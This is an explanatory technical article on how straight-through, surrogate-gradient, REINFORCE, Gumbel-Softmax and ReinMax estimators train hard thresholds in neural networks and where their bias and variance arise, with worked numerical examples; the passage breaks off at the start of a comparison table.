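# Straight-Through and Surrogate Gradient Estimators: How They Train Thresholds and Where They Are Biased

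## Why does a threshold give gradient descent nothing to follow?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how the error in its output would change if each of its adjustable numbers (its parameters) moved slightly, then moving each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. This fails for a unit with a hard threshold, which outputs 1 when its input passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Almost any tiny adjustment to the parameters behind the unit leaves its output the same, so the calculated effect on the error is zero and those parameters don't change.

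Straight-through estimators, surrogate gradients and kernel density estimates supply a substitute for the missing derivative. A straight-through estimator treats the threshold as if it copied its input. A surrogate gradient puts a smooth bump where the jump is, and a kernel estimate uses the examples near the threshold. All three let training proceed, but the derivative they give is generally somewhat wrong.

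Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, attribute the earlier move from hard-threshold neurons to smooth S-shaped units, called sigmoids, to this problem, because learning by gradients is impractical when the error is mostly flat. They went back to thresholds to save computation, since the program can skip the part of the network behind a switch that outputs an exact 0.

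### Forward and backward passes

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on an example. Its derivative with respect to one parameter is a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The gradient collects these slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest (*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, 2026). Gradient descent therefore takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

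Computing the gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows them on a chain of two steps, z = 3x + 1 followed by L = z². If x = 1, the forward pass computes and stores z = 4, then computes the loss, L = 16. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies the derivative of z², which is 2z = 8, by the derivative of 3x + 1, which is 3, to get 24. As a check, increasing x by 0.01 raises L by about 0.24, which is 24 times as much. A real network has many more steps, but each component still multiplies the gradient arriving from the loss side by its own local derivative and passes the product back.

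If any factor in that product is zero, the whole product is zero. The step function H outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. For example, a chain with a threshold at 2 could be z = 3x + 1, h = H(z − 2) and L = (h − 3)². At x = 0.3 the unit is off (z = 1.9) and the loss is 9. Raising x by 0.034 would switch the unit on and cut the loss to 4, but the backward pass multiplies −6 (from the loss) by 0 (from the step) by 3 and returns 0. Every parameter that affects the loss only through this unit also gets a gradient of 0.

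The slope is undefined at the jump. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) notes that thresholding in JAX and PyTorch, two of the standard libraries for training networks, gives zero or undefined gradients. Zero is the correct derivative away from the jump, as *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) points out, but it carries no information about the jump nearby.

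### The expected loss can still have a slope

The goal of training is to lower the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the data and over any random sampling inside the network. This average can have a nonzero slope even where the loss on each example is flat.

Suppose a unit flags every example whose score is above a threshold θ, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each flag adds a loss of 1. At θ = 0.50 the unit flags half the examples, so the expected loss is 0.50. Raising θ to 0.51 unflags 1% of the examples and lowers the expected loss to 0.49, which is a slope of −1. One of those unflagged examples might have a score of 0.507. Its loss is 1 for every threshold below 0.507 and 0 for every threshold above, so its derivative at θ = 0.50 is zero. The same is true of every other example, except that one scoring exactly 0.50 would have no derivative, and the probability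 of that is zero. Averaging the derivatives of the individual losses therefore gives 0, even though the derivative of the expected loss is −1.

The discrepancy arises because differentiating before averaging discards every flip. A derivative describes the effect of ever smaller moves. Across the whole population, halving the move halves the number of examples that flip, so the ratio stays at 1 however small the move gets. For a single example, the flip drops out of the calculation once the move is smaller than the example's distance from the threshold.

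Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, state the same inequality for the weights of a small network with on/off units. The expected gradient of the sample loss is not the gradient of the expected loss. For normally distributed inputs, they could derive an exact formula for the expected loss. It varies smoothly with the angle between the learned and correct weights, although the loss on any finite dataset is piecewise constant.

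More data makes the measured loss look smoother but no more differentiable. In the flagging example, the loss changes in steps of 0.1 with ten examples and 0.001 with a thousand. Yin and colleagues suggest that this smoother appearance is part of why substitute gradients work well on large datasets. But the loss is still flat between steps, so the backward pass still returns zero there.

### Two sources of smoothness

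In the flagging example, the unit was deterministic, so it would always make the same decision on the same example. The loss was smooth only because different examples had different scores, spread across the threshold. The steepness of the slope depends on how densely the scores lie at the threshold and how much each flip changes the loss. If only 0.1% of examples had scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the average slope there would be a tenth as large.

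Random sampling inside the unit can produce a smooth loss on a single example. Bengio and colleagues analyse a unit that computes a number a, its pre-activation, converts it into a probability p with a sigmoid, and outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the loss is L(1) when the unit fires and L(0) when it doesn't, the expected loss on that one example is

p · L(1) + (1 − p) · L(0),

and its slope with respect to a is p(1 − p) · [L(1) − L(0)]. At a = 0 the probability is 0.5. With L(1) = 1 and L(0) = 3 the expected loss is 2 and the slope is −0.5, so raising a lowers the loss. Any particular draw is as flat as before. Once the random number is fixed, a small change in a almost never alters the output.

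A network may have both kinds of randomness at once. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) separates the randomness of sampling within the system from that of choosing which data points go into a batch. The distinction matters for thresholds because Bengio and colleagues described the straight-through rule for units that sample, whereas the kernel estimator relies on the data to supply enough examples near the threshold. Some thresholds have neither source of randomness. For example, a deterministic switch whose setting does not depend on the input is either on for every example or off for every example, so even its expected loss is a step.

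### Bias and variance

A gradient estimator is a recipe for computing an approximate gradient from a limited sample. Its bias is the difference between its average value and the true gradient of the expected loss. Its variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one sample or batch to the next. (Neural networks also have additive parameters that go by the name of biases. Those are a separate matter, and "bias parameter" is the safer term for them.)

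In the flagging example, ordinary backpropagation returns 0 every time, although the true gradient is −1, so its bias is 1 and its variance is zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through the same combination for a step function with normally distributed noise added to its input. The noise turns the average output into a smooth curve, with a slope of about 0.40 at the centre if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Every sampled derivative is still zero, so the estimator's variance gives no sign of its bias.

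Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp gives a gradient that is right on average but can be zero in most batches. Suppose the unit's output climbs from 0 to 1 over a range of scores 0.001 wide. An example inside the ramp contributes a slope of −1,000, and one example in a thousand lands there, so the average is −1, which is correct. But about 90% of batches of 100 examples contain no such example and give an estimate of zero, while a batch with one gives −10. The variance per example is 999. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", meaning that an estimator that is correct on average can look consistently wrong in any sample of practical size.

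The average of N independent estimates has the same expected value as one estimate, but its variance is N times smaller. Averaging over 100,000 examples therefore reduces the ramp's standard deviation from about 32 to 0.1, centred on −1. Averaging doesn't help with the step, because all 100,000 estimates are zero.

In *Differential ML with a Difference*, Glasserman and Karmarkar (2025) measured how such a bias can affect a trained network. They studied an option that pays a fixed amount if an asset ends above a set price and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff rises steadily with the asset's starting price, but the derivative along each simulated price path is zero. Their network, trained only on payoffs from 512 starting prices, predicted option prices with a root mean squared error of 3.86. When they also trained it to match the path derivatives, the error rose to 19.71 because the network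 learned a curve that was far too flat. Training with unbiased estimates of the same slopes instead reduced the error to 1.01. They stress that extra training data can offset high variance but will not reduce this bias.

Bias is not always the first thing to fix. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because they come with convergence guarantees, but they also value low variance, which permits larger steps, and they allow that biased estimators can be useful if handled with care. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Suh and colleagues, examined whether bias from discontinuities was the main obstacle in simulated robot control. Switching estimators near the discontinuities helped in controlled studies, but on the practical control tasks, a method that managed variance without trying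 to detect discontinuities gave strong results. Glasserman and Karmarkar's case is extreme because the biased estimate contained no information.

### Three components with thresholds

In current work on understanding language models, learned thresholds probably matter most in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations (the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to its output) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, which is one unit of the autoencoder. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced a version in which each latent has its own threshold θ and a JumpReLU activation function, which leaves the pre-activation unchanged above θ and outputs zero below it. With θ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.6 stays 0.6 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.

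The threshold removes small false positives. The older ReLU activation cuts off only at zero, so weak spurious signals get through. Lowering the latent's bias would suppress them, but it would also shrink every genuine signal. A separate threshold avoids that trade-off but is difficult to train. Rajamanoharan and colleagues minimise reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active latent. The threshold θ enters this loss only through step functions, so it gets no gradient, and training it has to rely on the spread of the data. The weights of active latents still get a gradient from the reconstruction error, because JumpReLU has a slope of 1 above the threshold.

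The autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one for each of a model's 26 layers, have 425,984 latents in total, and each latent has a learned threshold. Adjusting that many thresholds by trial and error is impractical because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, changing N parameters one at a time takes about N times as much computation as a backward pass.

A mask is a set of learned on/off switches that decides which parts of a network to keep. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that can still do a given task. Each node gets a learned number, a step function turns that number into 0 or 1, and the result multiplies the node's activation. Training minimises the task loss and the size of the circuit together. The circuit for closing a string with the right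 kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The switches don't depend on the input, so averaging over the data doesn't smooth the step. Unless the designer adds noise, the true gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, and any useful training signal has to come from a substitute gradient.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, often to detect misuse. Its threshold, the score above which the system acts, usually plays no part in training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fit the probe with a smooth loss, then choose the threshold using validation data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) score every token (roughly, every word fragment) and raise an alert at the first score above the threshold, which they set so that the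 probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation records. Because the threshold is a single number, they can choose it by counting errors at each candidate value, without a gradient. The threshold's zero slope becomes a problem only when someone trains the probe, or the model it monitors, on the alarm decision itself.

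## What does the straight-through estimator compute, and when is it wrong?

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard threshold in the forward pass and replaces its derivative with 1 in the backward pass. The gradient with respect to the unit's output therefore passes unchanged to the threshold's input. For a unit that outputs 0 or 1 at random, this uses the slope of the loss at the sampled output to estimate how much the loss would change if the output went from 0 to 1. The estimate is right on average if the loss is linear in the unit's output, but it can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign if the loss curves between 0 and 1.

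### Where the rule came from

Yin and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron, a single thresholded unit that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. Suppose the unit outputs ŷ = H(w · x) for an input x and weights w, the correct output is y, and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)². The chain rule gives the gradient (ŷ − y) · H′ · x, which is zero because H′ is zero. Setting H′ to 1 leaves (ŷ − y) · x. Stepping against this gradient gives the perceptron learning rule, which adds a multiple of x to the weights if the unit output 0 and should have output 1, subtracts it if the unit output 1 and should have output 0, and does nothing if the output was correct.

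In a 2012 online lecture, Geoffrey Hinton described a version of the straight-through estimator for units that sample their output from a sigmoid probability. In the backward pass, he said, "we pretend that we've transmitted the real valued probability". A year later Bengio and colleagues named the method and credited Hinton, but their rule skips the sigmoid as well as the sampling in the backward pass. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, noticed that many later papers, including Yin and colleagues', attribute the two versions the wrong way round.

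Hinton's version works as follows:

1. Compute the pre-activation a and the probability p = sigmoid(a).
2. Draw the output h, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
3. Run the rest of the network on h and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate to h as usual, and use the resulting derivative as the gradient for p.
5. Multiply by the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p), to get the gradient for a, and continue backwards from there.

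In PyTorch, steps 2 to 4 need only one special line:

`h = p + (sample - p).detach()`

In the forward pass, p cancels, so h equals the sampled 0 or 1. In the backward pass, PyTorch treats the detached part as a constant, so the derivative of h with respect to p is 1. Detaching a term in this way is often called a stop-gradient.

Bengio and colleagues' version puts a in place of p in that line, which drops the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so dropping it makes the gradient of a rarely active unit about 100 times larger. For a single unit, the gradient keeps its sign, but in a network the change alters how much each unit contributes to the gradient of the weights in earlier layers. Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove that dropping the factor is fairly harmless if the original estimate is unbiased, because the update from the rescaled gradient will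 not point uphill on average. If the original estimate is already biased, rescaling can turn a useful direction into a harmful one.

The experimental evidence on the two versions is mixed. Bengio and colleagues tried both on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 switches decided which of 2,000 hidden units to compute, with about 10% on at a time. The version without the factor had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods they compared, while switches trained with an unbiased estimator had an error of 1.89%. Shekhovtsov and Yanush measured the gradients in a network that compresses text into binary codes, and found the version without the factor less accurate. Both results can be right, because a less accurate gradient can still lead to a lower test error on one small problem.

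### The rule as a linear approximation

Let f(h) be the loss when the unit outputs h and everything else stays fixed. The expected loss, p · f(1) + (1 − p) · f(0), has a slope in p of f(1) − f(0). Computing this exactly for a layer of a thousand units would need a thousand extra runs of the rest of the network, each with one unit flipped. The straight-through estimator avoids them by extrapolating from the output it sampled:

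- If h = 0, then f(1) ≈ f(0) + f′(0), so the slope is roughly f′(0).
- If h = 1, then f(0) ≈ f(1) − f′(1), so the slope is roughly f′(1).

Either way the estimate is f′(h), and its average is

p · f′(1) + (1 − p) · f′(0).

Shekhovtsov and Yanush derive the rule in this way and show that, for a single layer, the linear extrapolation is the only source of bias. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any loss that is linear in each unit separately, such as the product h₁h₂, even if it is not linear in all the units at once. If the loss is linear in all the units at once, the estimator also has zero variance.

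Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022) derive the same rule in a different way in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*. If p rises by a tiny amount ε, the unit's output usually stays the same, but occasionally it jumps from 0 to 1. At p = 0.6, a unit that is off switches on with probability 2.5ε. Their unbiased method computes how this unlikely jump would affect the rest of the program. A simpler "smoothed" method replaces the jump with a change of size 2.5ε that always happens, which ordinary backpropagation can handle. The straight-through estimator is a special case of the smoothed method.

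The smoothed method is exact if the rest of the program is linear across the possible jumps, even if it isn't linear everywhere. For example, Arya and colleagues cubed a random count that falls between 28 and 137 about half the time. The cube function curves strongly over that range, but the bias was below 0.5% because the method only uses small jumps in the count. An on/off unit has no small jumps, since every switch covers the whole distance between 0 and 1.

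### A worked example

Suppose the loss is f(h) = (h − 0.45)². It is 0.2025 when the unit is off and 0.3025 when it is on, so the unit should always be off. The true slope of the expected loss in p is 0.3025 − 0.2025 = +0.1 for every p, so gradient descent on it would lower p to 0.

The derivative of the loss is 2(h − 0.45), which is −0.9 at h = 0 and 1.1 at h = 1. At p = 0.2 the straight-through estimate is therefore −0.9 in 80% of draws and 1.1 in the other 20%, and its average is

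0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.5.

This has the wrong sign and is five times too large. Its bias is −0.6. For other values of p the average is 2(p − 0.45):

| p | Expected loss | True slope | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2025 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2225 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2725 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3025 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Training raises p from 0.2 until it settles around 0.45, which increases the expected loss from 0.2225 to 0.2475. Drawing more samples or dropping the sigmoid factor would not change where p settles.

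A unit that could output any number would do best to output 0.45. The average estimate, 2(p − 0.45), is the slope of (p − 0.45)², which is the loss the unit would have if it output p itself. But when the unit can output only 0 or 1, its expected loss is (p − 0.45)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the variance of the output, and the estimator leaves it out. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a more extreme case, in which a unit outputs −1 or 1 and the loss is the square of the output. The loss is always 1, so changing p cannot reduce it, but the estimator still pushes p towards 0.5.

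The bias also depends on how one writes the loss. Since h² = h when h is 0 or 1, the loss in the example equals 0.1h + 0.2025 at both possible outputs. This form is linear, so the straight-through estimate is exactly 0.1 on every draw. The two formulas differ only at values the unit never outputs. Rewriting can correct the bias for simple losses, but *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (Pervez, 2018) explains why it rarely helps in practice. Every function of on/off variables has a form that is linear in each of them, and differentiating that form would give an unbiased estimate, but a neural network doesn't normally provide its loss in that form.

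### When the sign is right

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is biased but say it has the right sign for a single layer of units. The one-unit example above is a counterexample, because the average estimate is negative and the true slope is positive for every p below 0.45.

The claim does hold if the loss is monotone in the unit's output, so that it only rises or only falls as h goes from 0 to 1. Then f′(0), f′(1) and f(1) − f(0) can't have opposite signs, so the estimate and the true slope can't either. A fixed penalty for each active unit is monotone. The usual loss for a yes/no classifier is also monotone if the score is a weighted sum of the units, because switching a unit on moves the score in a fixed direction on any one example. Squared error is often not monotone, because the value of h that minimizes it can lie between 0 and 1.

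Even then, the estimate is only guaranteed to have the right sign for each example separately. Suppose one example has a true slope of +1.0 and an estimate of +0.5, and another has a true slope of −0.8 and an estimate of −1.6. Both estimates have the right sign, but they add up to −1.1, while the true slopes add up to +0.2.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove a guarantee based on curvature for losses that aren't monotone. With outputs of 0 and 1, the update points in a valid descent direction if, for every unit in the layer, the average estimate is larger in size than half the maximum second derivative of the loss with respect to that unit. In the example the second derivative is 2, so the average estimate would have to exceed 1 in size. Near p = 0 it is −0.9, just short of the bound, and the sign is wrong. They also cite a loss from Tokui and Sato, h − sin(2πh), for which the sign is wrong at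 every p. This loss rises by 1 from h = 0 to h = 1 but slopes downwards at both points, so the estimate is always about −5.3.

The problem seems worst in small layers. Shekhovtsov and Yanush compared the estimates with near-exact gradients in their text network, using codes of 8, 64 and 256 bits. With short codes, the straight-through estimators consistently gave the wrong gradient direction, and in the 8- and 64-bit networks the training loss stalled or even rose. The estimates became more accurate as they added bits. Their analysis predicts this, at least at the start of training, because each unit in a wide layer has a small effect on the next layer's inputs, and the loss is closer to linear over a small change.

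### Thresholds without randomness

Many networks drop the random draw, output H(a − θ), and use a derivative of 1 in the backward pass. The size of the gradient then doesn't depend on how far a lies from the threshold θ, so an example that needs a large change in a to flip the output counts as much as one that needs a small change.

The straight-through gradient can be wrong even for a linear loss. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the earlier flagging example, but flagging an example now adds 1 to the loss if its score is below 0.6 and subtracts 1 if it is above. The best threshold is 0.6. The true slope of the expected loss in θ is −1 below that point and +1 above it, because only the examples right at the threshold change sides. The straight-through gradient is −1 for every example scoring below 0.6 and +1 for every example scoring above it, whatever the value of θ, so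 its average is always −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. Gradient descent from θ = 0.5 therefore raises the threshold past 0.6 until the unit flags nothing. The expected loss improves from −0.3 to −0.4, then worsens to 0.

The deterministic rule also depends on the arbitrary choice of how to write the unit. A unit that switches on when a > 0 behaves the same as one that switches on when a³ > 0. But if the backward pass replaces the step with the identity, the second unit's gradient includes an extra factor of 3a², which is 0.03 at a = 0.1 and 12 at a = 2. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that Hinton's rule avoids this problem for random units, because its backward pass uses the slope of the unit's actual firing probability, which doesn't depend on how the threshold is written.

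The paper also shows that the deterministic rule becomes a reasonable substitute for the random one as the units' outputs become nearly certain, because the two rules then converge. In the paper's measurements, though, leaving out the randomness added bias.

### An update that follows no version of the objective

In the (h − 0.45)² example, the average estimate was the slope of a sensible function, (p − 0.45)², which matches the true loss at p = 0 and p = 1 and differs from it only in between. But Yin and colleagues remark that straight-through updates are generally not the gradient of any function, and Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, give a small example in which no continuous curve with the right endpoints would fit.

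Le and Ngo's example comes from route planning. A planner can store each location's distance to a landmark. The difference between two locations' stored distances is a lower bound on the distance between them, and a larger bound makes the search faster. The example uses a graph with four nodes: a start, a target 2 units away, and two landmarks, of which the planner can keep one. Landmark A is 3 from the start and 1 from the target, so it gives a bound of 2. Landmark B is 1 from the start and 2 from the target, so it gives a bound of only 1, and the planner should keep A.

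To learn this choice by gradient ascent, they give A a weight of p and B a weight of 1 − p. The blended objective is the absolute value of the weighted sum of the signed differences, |2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4 its slope is +3, so p should rise. But the forward pass picks only B, which has the larger weight. B's signed difference is −1, where the absolute value has a slope of −1. The backward pass multiplies this by 3, the slope of the blend inside the absolute value, and returns −3. The update therefore lowers p, moving away from A, the better landmark.

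The update is −3 for every p below 0.5 and +3 for every p above 0.5, so training locks in whichever landmark starts with the larger weight. These updates cannot be the slopes of a continuous curve joining the objective's two values, which are 1 when the planner keeps B and 2 when it keeps A. Such a curve would have to rise by 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, but a curve with these slopes would fall by 1.5 and then rise by 1.5, for no net change.

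Le and Ngo left random noise out of this version to isolate the bias. They also trained a straight-through selector with noise on 19 combinations of graph and memory budget, using eight graphs. On average it achieved 95.1% of the objective value of a simple greedy search, while a method that used exact gradients achieved 99.5%. The two methods also differ in how they represent and round the choice, so the estimator may not account for the whole gap.

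### Several layers

Randomness matters even more in deeper networks. Averaging over the data can smooth the loss for the first layer of thresholds, since its inputs vary continuously. But the second layer receives only a finite set of on/off patterns, so, as Shekhovtsov and Yanush point out, the expected loss of a deterministic network is not smooth in that layer's parameters, even with unlimited data.

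Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, derive the straight-through rule for networks that add noise before every threshold. The noise makes the expected loss smooth in the parameters of all layers. An exact calculation would have to sum over all possible on/off patterns, because flipping one unit changes the firing probabilities of every unit in the next layer, and so on through the network. They first replace a unit's random draw with a weighted sum over its two states, which is exact and makes the gradient depend on the difference that flipping the unit would make in later layers. They then make three approximations.

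The straight-through estimator treats the next layer's units one at a time, so it can miss the effect of their changing together. Suppose flipping one unit raises the firing probabilities of two units in the next layer from 0.5 to 0.7. The probability that both fire rises from 0.25 to 0.49, a change of 0.24. Adding the effects of changing each unit alone gives only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

The straight-through estimator approximates each change in firing probability with a straight line. Suppose a flip from 0 to 1 raises the next unit's pre-activation from 0 to 4. With a sigmoid, the firing probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98. The sigmoid's slope at 0 is 0.25, so the linear estimate of the rise is 1.0, which is about twice the true rise and more than the maximum possible rise of 0.50. If the flip raises the pre-activation by only 0.2, the linear estimate is 0.050 and the true change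 is 0.0498.

The straight-through estimator replaces the change in the loss with its derivative. It does this once, after the last layer of thresholds, and the approximation is the same as in the single-layer case.

The result is ordinary backpropagation with Hinton's rule at every threshold. The gradient for the last thresholded layer contains only the error from the loss. Each earlier layer adds errors from treating units separately and from straightening their firing probabilities. The first two approximations work well when each unit has little influence on the next layer, which is more likely in wide layers.

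Shekhovtsov and colleagues tested this by comparing the straight-through rule with an estimator that treats units one at a time but computes the changes in firing probability and loss exactly. In a network with three layers of five units, small enough for them to calculate the true gradient, the straight-through rule was always less accurate. The two methods performed almost identically in a network with eight convolutional layers trained to classify small photographs.

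## Can the bias be removed, and what does that cost?

An unbiased gradient estimate for units that sample their output has existed since 1992. It uses the loss's value but not its derivative, which makes it very noisy in a network with many such units. ReinMax, a 2023 refinement of the straight-through estimator, uses the derivative and is unbiased for quadratic losses, but it is noisier than the original estimator. No estimator that uses only the derivative at the sampled output can be unbiased for every loss.

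The example is again the loss f(h) = (h − 0.45)², for a unit that switches on with probability p = 0.2. Training adjusts the unit's pre-activation a (its logit), so the slopes below are with respect to a. Each equals the slope with respect to p times the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p) = 0.16. The true slope of the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, and the straight-through estimate averages −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08.

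### REINFORCE

The unbiased method is the score-function estimator, better known as REINFORCE. The expected loss is the sum of P(h) · f(h) over the possible outputs, and only the probabilities depend on a. Its slope is therefore the sum of f(h) · dP(h)/da. Rewriting dP(h)/da as P(h) · d log P(h)/da turns this sum into an average over draws, so a single draw gives the unbiased estimate

f(h) · d log P(h)/da, which for a sigmoid unit is f(h) · (h − p).

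In the example, the estimate is 0.3025 × 0.8 = 0.242 if the unit is on and 0.2025 × (−0.2) = −0.0405 if it is off. The average is 0.2 × 0.242 − 0.8 × 0.0405 = 0.016, which is the true slope. But the standard deviation is 0.113, seven times the slope, so it takes about 200 draws to reduce the standard error of the average to half the slope.

The noise is large because both losses are positive, so every update makes the sampled output less likely, whichever it was. The useful signal is the small difference between the two updates. Adding 10 to both losses would not change which output is better, but it would raise the standard deviation to 4.1. When there are many possible outcomes, rare ones add more noise. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the high variance to the weight 1/P(h) that comes from differentiating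 the logarithm.

### Control variates

Subtracting a constant b from the loss does not change the estimate's average, because h − p averages zero. If b is the mean loss, 0.2225, the estimate becomes 0.064 when the unit is on and 0.004 when it is off. Its average is still 0.016, but its standard deviation falls from 0.113 to 0.024. In practice, a running average of recent losses can serve as b.

This is the simplest example of a control variate, which is a quantity that is correlated with the estimate and has a known average. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) gives the general method, which is to subtract a multiple of the control variate from each draw and then add back that multiple of its average. The best choice of multiple multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the control variate. A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance.

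Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce REINFORCE's variance enough in a network with many sampling units. Suppose the loss is the sum of 1,000 terms like the one in the example, each from an independent unit. The total varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and for any one unit, almost all of that variation comes from the other 999. REINFORCE multiplies the total by each unit's h − p, so even after subtracting the mean, the estimate for one unit has a standard deviation of about 0.5, or 32 times the true slope. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem because the derivative with respect to one unit's output depends only on that unit's term.

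*MuProp* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2015) combines the two approaches. It runs the network a second time with each unit outputting its probability p instead of a sample, and uses the loss and derivatives from this run to build a linear prediction of the sampled loss. This prediction is the control variate. Backpropagation gives its contribution to the gradient, and REINFORCE estimates only the contribution of what the prediction missed. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but its noise depends on how close the loss is to linear. In the one-unit example, the loss curves so much that a single MuProp draw has a standard deviation of 0.208, compared with 0.113 for plain REINFORCE.

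Gu and colleagues tested networks that predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With two layers of 200 sampling units, the test loss was 63.2 for REINFORCE with three noise-reduction techniques, 56.7 for MuProp and 56.1 for the biased straight-through estimator. With a third layer, the losses were 100.6, 57.2 and 54.4, respectively. MuProp clearly beat the straight-through estimator on some other tasks.

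### Gumbel-Softmax and its temperature

Another approach makes the sampling differentiable. A model can sample one of several options by adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's score and picking the option with the highest noisy score. Each option is then picked with exactly the probability that a softmax, the sigmoid's counterpart for several options, would assign it from the original scores. Picking the highest is still a hard decision, so the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces it with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature τ. The output is a set of fractions that add up to 1, and a low temperature pushes one of them close to 1.

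For an on/off unit, the noise reduces to a single random number ε. The unit is on if a + ε > 0, and the relaxed output is s = sigmoid((a + ε)/τ). Hard-concrete gates, a common choice for learned masks, stretch and clip this output so that it can reach exactly 0 or 1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) also introduced a straight-through version, which sends the hard 0 or 1 forward and uses the derivative of s in the backward pass. Its estimate is

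f′(h) · s(1 − s)/τ.

The temperature τ controls how the gradient is spread over the draws. If a + ε = −2, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the factor s(1 − s)/τ from 0.105 to about 0.00000002. If a + ε = −0.05, the same change raises the factor from 0.25 to 2.35. At a low temperature, most draws contribute almost nothing and a few contribute a lot. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as regions where the output is nearly constant, separated by sharp boundaries.

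A high temperature gives steadier estimates of the wrong quantity. At τ = 1 and p = 0.5, the factor averages 1/6, when the correct value is p(1 − p) = 1/4, so the estimate is a third too small even for a linear loss. As τ approaches zero this error disappears. Only draws with a + ε close to zero still matter, half of them just above zero and half just below, and the average estimate approaches

p(1 − p) · ½[f′(0) + f′(1)].

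In the example this is 0.16 × ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.016, the true slope. It is generally wrong for losses that are not quadratic. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves, in a more general setting, that the bias of straight-through Gumbel-Softmax need not vanish as the temperature goes to zero. The bias arises because the forward pass uses the hard output and the backward pass uses the soft one.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows the trade-off between bias and variance in a simulation that runs over many time steps. At a temperature of τ = 1, the estimates clustered tightly, but their average drifted further from the true gradient with each step. At τ = 0.1, the average was close to the true gradient, but the individual estimates were widely scattered. At τ = 0.5, both errors were small. Some of the difficulty may come from using the same temperature in the forward and backward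 passes. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a separate temperature for each pass, and this consistently beat single-temperature methods on three tasks. The two temperatures in the best pairs were far from equal.

### ReinMax

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, arrived at the average of f′(0) and f′(1) without any Gumbel noise. Their method, ReinMax, works as follows for an on/off unit:

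1. The slope in p is f(1) − f(0), which equals the area under the derivative f′ between 0 and 1.
2. The straight-through estimator approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the derivative at the sampled end. In the example that gives −0.9 or 1.1.
3. A trapezoid is more accurate. Its area is ½[f′(0) + f′(1)] = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which is exact because the derivative of a quadratic is a straight line.
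4. A single draw supplies only one of the two derivatives. Dividing it by twice the probability of the sampled output corrects for how often each one turns up. This gives −0.9/1.6 = −0.5625 in 80% of draws and 1.1/0.4 = 2.75 in the other 20%, with an average of 0.1.
5. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives the slope in the pre-activation, −0.09 or 0.44, with an average of 0.016.

The whole estimate is f′(h) · p(1 − p) / (2P(h)). Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass and no second derivatives. For a choice among several options, Liu and colleagues apply the same trapezoidal rule to every pair.

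The estimators compare as follows at p = 0.2:

| Estimator | Unit off (80%) | Unit on (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
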